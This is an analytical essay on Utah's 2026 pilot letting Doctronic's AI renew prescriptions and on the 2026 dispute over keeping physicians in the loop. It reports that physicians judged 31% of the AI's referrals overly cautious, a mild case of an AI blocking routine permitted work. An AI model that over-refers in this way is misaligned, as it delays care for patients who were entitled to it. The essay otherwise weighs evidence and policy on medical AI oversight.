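In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video, could use its AI to renew prescriptions for residents. Utah has a programme under which a state office can suspend certain rules so that a company can test a new use of AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood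 pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may extend a prescription that a clinician has already written for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A renewal costs the patient $4 and runs like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, it refers the request to a physician.
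3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they do not, or if they conflict, a physician takes over. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.
5. The pharmacist, who can tell that the renewal came from an AI, may refer it back to a physician.

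The agreement reduces physician review in phases. A physician approves each of the first 250 renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians check the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% each month. The sequence resembles the training of a new doctor, and the early results describe an AI whose every decision is reviewed by a physician. In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

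Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to physicians, who thought 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore questioned about six or seven renewals and thought about nine referrals unnecessary. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. Approving more would save physicians' time, but unless the AI also gets better information, it would probably let through more renewals that a physician would question.

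In its figure of 97% agreement, Doctronic counted a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information before renewing, not the 91% that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the score. The physicians also judged cases on the information that the AI had collected, so they could notice a bad conclusion but had little chance of noticing a kidney problem that the patient had not mentioned.

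*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives later figures, which Doctronic reported to the state and journalists obtained. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and in each of these both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. After about three months, the state's office had said that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure them in later phases.

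### What the AI has no record of

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it was running. In April it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that every refill requires a new check of doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The pilot continued, and the state's AI office set up a joint working group with the board.

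In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered the medical objection at more length. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has had, while a full medical record may also include blood tests, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge notes and problems the patient might not mention. Weed wanted every order linked to a problem list. Doctronic's AI has no such list, and relies on the patient to say what the drug is for and what has changed.

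But the memorandum also argues that the usual ways of getting a refill are often no better. Covering doctors approve batches of refill requests with little review of each, telehealth doctors renew drugs without having the patient's records, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own files. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, without requiring either.

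This argument is reasonable for an antihistamine and much weaker for some other drugs on the list. The memorandum says that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes that Doctronic have recent blood test results before renewing two drugs that were on the list, chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and apixaban, a blood thinner. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Pharmacists quoted in Drug Topics (2026) object that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril.

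### Rules and responsibility

IDx-DR went on sale after a trial with targets that its designers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, whereas Doctronic's AI went into use because a state agreed not to enforce its own rules. Evidence about Doctronic's AI is accumulating while patients use it. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

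Utah agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. It left patients' right to sue intact. In its terms of service, however, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. A *JAMA Internal Medicine* article from the end of August, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required arbitration.

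Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. But a patient harmed by a bad renewal might have to work out whether to blame the company, the physician who reviewed earlier cases, the pharmacy or the state. The law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not settled such questions, mostly because nobody has yet brought them a case.

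Even so, Utah has also approved Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports pilots by two more companies, Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems in the state, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment. Doctronic has held talks in Arizona and Wyoming, and Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes for suspending rules. By contrast, an Illinois law of August 2025 was one of the first to prohibit AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to Utah's licensing board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

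### Checking the answer and shifting the work

All three systems answer a narrow question and can pass doubtful cases to a clinician, but they differ in how easily their errors can be found. If an insulin dose is too low, the patient's blood sugar is still high the next morning, and the rules raise the dose. Experts can grade the same eyes as the retinal software and count its mistakes before anyone relies on it. Neither kind of check works for prescription renewals. A patient who should have stopped a drug may feel well for months, and if she then falls ill, perhaps nobody will connect the illness with the renewal. Comparing the system's decisions with a physician's is a weak substitute, because the physician may have renewed the drug out of habit. Renewing prescriptions may therefore be the hardest of the three tasks to test, although it looks the most like paperwork.

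Removing the clinician from one step also gives other people new work:

| | Work the software takes over | Work for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal camera | An eye specialist's reading of the retina | Clinic staff take the pictures and give eye drops; specialists see the referrals, nearly a third of them false alarms |
| Insulin software | A clinician's changes to the dose | The patient measures and reports her blood sugar every day; a clinician sets the protocol |
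| Prescription renewal | A clinician's approval of a refill | The patient supplies her own history; pharmacists query doubtful renewals; physicians review samples and take referrals |

Some of these trade-offs are worthwhile. Four hours of training for a clinic assistant costs far less than training an eye specialist, and patients in the insulin trial reported less distress about their diabetes despite the daily routine. Weed wanted patients to do more of this work, but he also wanted them to have their full medical record. A Doctronic patient has to remember whether her last kidney test was normal, and the state has exempted the company from the usual duty to keep a record and give her access to it.

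Renewals also used to bring some patients back to a doctor who might notice a new problem. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. Patients lose this check only if they would otherwise have had the visit, and someone with no regular doctor might instead have run out of pills. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody yet knows how people who choose the service differ from other patients, so the pilot's data cannot yet show which situation is more common.

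## The 2026 dispute over keeping a doctor in the loop

The doctors who objected to Utah's prescription pilot wanted a physician to stay involved in each decision. American medical organisations have held that view since well before ChatGPT, but articles in two leading journals challenged it in 2026. One in the *BMJ* argued that a supervising doctor is a poor safeguard against a machine's mistakes. An essay in *JAMA* argued that, in much of medicine, the doctor will soon make the machine's results worse.

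### "Augmented intelligence" as a policy term

The American Medical Association (AMA) chose the term "augmented intelligence" before it had a policy on AI. A May 2018 report to its trustees, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, called the term more appropriate in healthcare than "artificial intelligence" because it reflects what clinicians can do when they work with computers. The AMA adopted its first AI policy a month later. In the announcement (AMA, 2018), board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician" can improve care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone".

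The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) added rules on payment and liability. In August 2026, the same week as the *JAMA* essay, the association published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It lists five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and advancing the profession.

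| AMA document | What it asks of or promises doctors | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Help design AI and learn to work with it | Build tools that are transparent, clinically validated and do not worsen health disparities |
| 2019 | No penalty for declining to use AI while standards are unsettled | Accept liability when an autonomous system fails or misdiagnoses; no contracts that hide flaws |
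| 2026 | Stay accountable for judgement, and train successors who can still judge independently | Build trustworthy products informed by clinical practice and patients' priorities |

The 2026 framework acknowledges that doctors will stop doing some tasks, and says its aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It is much vaguer about developers than the 2019 policy and does not mention liability.

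The American College of Physicians took a similar position in a 2024 paper, whose central recommendation is that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making (Medical Xpress, *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it*, 2024). In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies that call AI "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The policies also cover insurers' use of AI to decide which treatments to pay for, where patients have as much reason as doctors to want a person involved.

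Ehrenfeld's empirical claim is true of some systems but has not held up as a general rule. In three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians using AI did better than either clinicians or AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, points out that AI has outperformed people who had access to the same AI, and concludes that this contradicts the "fundamental theorem" of informatics. But Friedman's theorem does not compare a person using a computer with the computer alone. The trials contradict the stronger claim that the pair outperforms both the person and the computer working alone.

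The term "augmented intelligence" implies no such prediction. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* defines it as a way of thinking about AI that focuses on its assistive role. When Engelbart wrote of augmenting people, he meant that they had become able to understand and solve more, whereas the AMA applies the word to medical AI in general, whether or not a given tool improves anyone's decisions. Its 2019 policy has rules for "autonomous AI systems", which is close to a contradiction if "AI" stands for "augmented intelligence".

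The policies also protect doctors' interests. They list physicians' professional satisfaction among the four aims AI should serve, oppose any requirement to use it, and would make payment depend on AI following "clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians". That condition could count against a system that reaches better decisions in an unfamiliar way. Other parts, such as the ban on contracts that conceal flaws, mainly protect patients. MDedge reports that in June 2024 the AMA's delegates debated whether to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, but could not agree and postponed the decision.

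Most doctors seem to agree that a doctor should stay in the loop. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a 2026 survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. The survey measured doctors' opinions, not whether their oversight improves care.

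### The case for taking the doctor out

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the *JAMA* essay with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* makes an argument in three steps:

1. Language models already match or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
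2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who use it may lose skill.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together.

For these tasks, then, a doctor who supervises the AI will tend to lower the quality of care. The essay forecasts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

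The essay draws on studies published since January 2024 for the five tasks. The next table shows the results that *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (Medical Economics and epocrates, 2026) reports from the essay. AMIE is a conversational system from Google.

| Task | Test | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | AMIE, 159 simulated consultations: favourable ratings for taking a medical history | 85% | 50% |
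| Diagnosis | ChatGPT o3, complex cases: correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 hard cases | About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19% lower cost | |
| Treatment | AMIE, simulated consultations: appropriate treatment prescribed | 90% | 37% |

Strict marking can't explain gaps this large, but the doctors were at a disadvantage. Those who competed with Microsoft's system had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, and those who competed with AMIE consulted by text. For chronic disease, the essay cites the insulin trial at Stanford. Fixed rules set the dose in that trial, so it is weak evidence of how a language model would treat a patient with diabetes and four other conditions.

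The rows also describe different systems, each tested on one part of a consultation. *Beyond autonomy* (Bagci, 2026), a commentary by a radiology researcher, describes a Stanford experiment in which combining the best available AI agent for each subtask did not produce the best diagnostic system. One component of the combined system interpreted laboratory results with 85.5% accuracy, but the whole system reached the right diagnosis only 67.7% of the time, against 77.4% for a system of weaker agents that worked together better. A single strong model that does all five tasks might avoid this problem, but researchers would have to test it from the first question to the prescription.

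The essay discounts a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is fair, since newer models do much better on the same cases. But the essay also relies on the 2023 trial of GPT-4, in which assisted doctors did much worse than in Everett and colleagues' later trial of the same model.

The evidence that the gap will widen because models are improving is much stronger than the evidence that it will widen because doctors are losing skill. The colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain how much skill doctors lose, and the argument hardly depends on them. Deskilling is also a problem for the essay's proposal, since doctors who hand over a task entirely will get no practice at it. Emanuel accepts part of this. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he said hospitals will still need doctors who can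 work without AI when a power failure or cyberattack takes the computers down.

The third step rests on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. To explain this, the essay cites algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among experts.

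It also compares medicine to chess. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and programs. Those dates also support the other side, because teams apparently stayed ahead for some years after a program beat the champion. Medicine could go through a similar period, and nobody knows how long it would last.

The essay concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still found doctors did as well as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. It treats radiology as an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, and it leaves out surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

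Two of the four co-authors would profit if regulators accepted the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, which he has said he founded to prove that AI could outperform people at the cognitive work of medicine. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The AMA's members have the opposite interest. Readers therefore have reason to check the reasoning on both sides, though having an interest in the outcome doesn't make an argument wrong.

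### Wachter's best tier of care

The essay singles out one opponent, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. His book *A Giant Leap* argues that the highest tier of care will come from doctors aided by AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Walker and Gorenstein's interview with him, *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (2026), presents him as cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a golden age of medicine. In another interview, Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he hoped that AI would take over the typing and form-filling that distract doctors. A visit could then be a meeting between an expert in medicine and a patient who is "an expert in their own problems" and better informed because of AI.

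Despite his "economy class" remark, Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given curated facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI eventually to learn to summarize messy real cases accurately. He objects that the essay neglects the many things physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, which patients will continue to value. He compares the doctor to a hotel doorman. An owner who replaces the doorman with an automatic door may discover only afterwards that the doorman also watched for trouble and knew the guests.

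Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that keeping doctors in the loop, unlike keeping doormen, can kill people. They cited an estimate that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home were taking drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for their age. They compared supervision by doctors to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they said would cause 70% more deaths than driverless cars.

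The figures on doctors' errors are a strong argument for changing something, but they come mostly from doctors working without AI and don't show how many errors AI would make with the same patients. The analogy with driving also assumes that medicine, like driving, is a single task in which a good result is easy to recognise.

### Getting the facts from the patient

Wachter and Emanuel disagree more sharply over whether AI can collect the facts itself. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which people without medical training used AI to work out what was wrong with the patient in a written scenario. They did much worse than the AI alone when researchers gave it the full case. Wachter attributed this to patients usually not knowing which details matter, which means somebody has to ask about them.

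Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms. A scenario might describe the worst headache of the person's life, and the participant would tell the AI about a "bad headache". They argued that someone actually in that much pain would say so. The criticism is reasonable, although real patients also play down symptoms, forget them or think them irrelevant. AMIE's results do not settle the point, because it questioned actors.

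Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned the patients in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patients and made their own, which were worse on average. The AI collected the facts from real patients itself, as the essay says it can, and did better than the combination of doctor and AI that the essay criticises. But the physicians may not have read the AI's advice. At Penda Health, officers pressed the AI button in only about a fifth of visits. The study shows that the AI's recommendations were better than the physicians', but is less clear about whether supervision makes good advice worse. It also measured recommendations, not patient outcomes.

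*The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine* (Chida, 2026) gives an example of what a written case can leave out. As a medical student in Miami, Natasha Chida saw a woman with abdominal pain and constipation and diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising physician, who had known the woman for years, asked her the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the floor. He told her gently that she seemed worried. She said that her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. They spent the next 15 minutes discussing her fears and what the news meant for her own screening.

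The diagnosis did not change, so Chida would have received full marks in a trial that scored only the diagnosis. The plan did change, because a sister with colon cancer affects when a woman should start screening. Weed would have pointed out that a program that asked every patient about family history might have found out about the sister too, and expert judges rated AMIE's questions about family history more highly than the physicians'. But noticing that a particular patient is frightened is a different task. A program that communicates by text chat cannot see her face, and it would need to have known her as long as the doctor had.

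### What the other critics add

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, answered more briskly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and said that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is "an art". The first point is largely compatible with the essay's argument, since emergency care needs people to examine, inject and resuscitate. The appeal to art is weaker because it doesn't identify anything a trial could check. Doctors gave Weed much the same answer in the 1970s.

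A more testable objection is that doing the right things may not make patients better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on process measures do not necessarily mean better care. Most of the studies behind the essay measure steps such as choosing a test or naming a diagnosis. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which advice from a language model improved the ratings for diagnoses and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly argued that, without evidence from real practice, the claim that AI outperforms doctors "remains unproven".

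That objection applies to both sides. Since the Kenyan officers often ignored valid alerts, a supporter of the essay could argue that the trial shows how good advice can fail to help patients when a person has to act on it. Confirming either reading would require a group of patients treated by AI alone, and Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment discourages such trials. He also said that people are more forgiving of "death by human than death by machine".

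### Who answers for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, two physicians who worked on the GPT-4 trials, accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that the doctor's role rests on accountability instead. Deciding what to do about a diagnosis means choosing which risks a particular patient should run, and that choice has no answer key. Guidelines come from trials whose participants often differ from the patient being treated, so departing from the standard answer can be good medicine, but "someone must answer for that deviation". A clinician who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

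This is the best reason given for keeping a doctor in the loop, because it would hold even if AI were always right on questions that have a right answer. But Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in it. A doctor who approves 200 AI recommendations in a morning doesn't meet that standard, so their argument doesn't support routine sign-off.

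Having a stake can also distort judgement. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need. The patient has the largest stake because she will live with the outcome. Weed concluded from this that patients should make the decisions, with the doctor as an adviser. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to work with patients on hard choices, but they leave ownership of the decision with the clinician.

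*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026) examines how accountability affects a doctor who has to check AI. In its hypothetical example, an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid with ultrasound judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the software is right.

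Suppose the doctor is 98% sure that the nodule is harmless. Ordering a biopsy protects her in every case, while overriding the software exposes her in one case out of 50 and takes more work. Even a doctor whose judgement is better than the software's therefore has a reason to go along with it. This differs from automation bias, because she may know that the software is probably wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this advice rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex systems they cannot inspect. The advice shifts final responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors. The problem is worse where nobody else has checked the software.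 Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but many hospital risk scores and the general-purpose language models used in primary care go unregulated.

Under the AMA's 2019 policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability because they are best placed to prevent failures. If a physician must approve every output, the system is no longer autonomous and the policy no longer covers it. By insisting on keeping a doctor in the loop, the AMA may be helping to shift onto its own members the liability it wanted developers to accept.

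The *BMJ* and *JAMA* articles therefore agree that a doctor checking AI is an unreliable safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that patients need other protections as well, whereas the *JAMA* essay concludes that for some tasks patients would be better off without the doctor's review.

### Testing the inference

The formula for an assisted clinician shows when the essay's third step is right. The doctor improves on the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

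Emanuel used the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and so makes ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who catches half of them fixes five, but does more harm than good if they wrongly overrule the AI in more than five of the other 9,990 cases, or about one in 2,000. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system, ended up with a wrong answer in about one in ten of the cases it had got right. Doctors would surely trust a 99.9% accurate system more than those physicians trusted CORA, but Emanuel is right about a task like this, because they would have to trust the system almost completely to avoid doing harm.

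However, the condition does not include the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor can improve on an AI that is much better than she is alone, provided she overrules it rarely and at the right moments. So the essay's claim that an AI better than the doctor also beats the pair is a pattern in the experiments so far, but it doesn't follow logically and can fail for identifiable reasons.

One reason for a doctor to overrule an AI is that she has information it lacks. Suppose an AI is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, and 200 of its 500 errors occur because the notes lack something a doctor can see, feel or hear from the patient. A doctor who overrules the AI only when she has such information might correct 160 of those errors and change 50 right answers to wrong ones, bringing the number of right answers to 9,610. If she also overrules it when they have the same information, she might correct 50 of the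 other 300 errors but change another 300 right answers to wrong ones, reducing the number to 9,360.

In most vignette trials, everything the doctor knew was on the page, so the trials measured only disagreements over shared facts and gave doctors no chance to contribute in this way. The example supports keeping someone who can see and touch the patient to gather data, but it doesn't show that this person must be a doctor who makes the decision. The doctor could type in what she had noticed and let the AI answer again, and Weed's nurses were good at finding things that doctors missed.

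The other reason is that cases can be sorted by how sure the AI is. Suppose that the same AI is sure of its answer in 8,000 of the 10,000 cases, where it is right 99% of the time, and unsure in the other 2,000, where it is right 79% of the time. Suppose also that the doctor keeps 95% of the AI's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Right answers in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
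| AI alone | 9,500 |
| Doctor reviews every case | 9,225 |
| Doctor reviews only the 2,000 unsure cases | 9,589 |

The doctor is no better at judging the AI in the last row than in the row above. She helps there because the cases she sees include enough AI errors for her to find. The example assumes that she does as well on hard cases as on easy ones, and that the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Breast screening programmes have shown that a similar arrangement can work on a large scale. Bagci, who opposes autonomous AI for complex decisions, accepts it for low-risk tasks done in large numbers, and cites software that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

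Sorting still leaves 80 errors among the 8,000 cases that no doctor looks at. The AMA's 2019 policy would hold the developer responsible for those errors. Parsons and Rodman want a clinician who reasons about each decision and has something to lose if it is wrong, and under this arrangement only one patient in five would have such a clinician.
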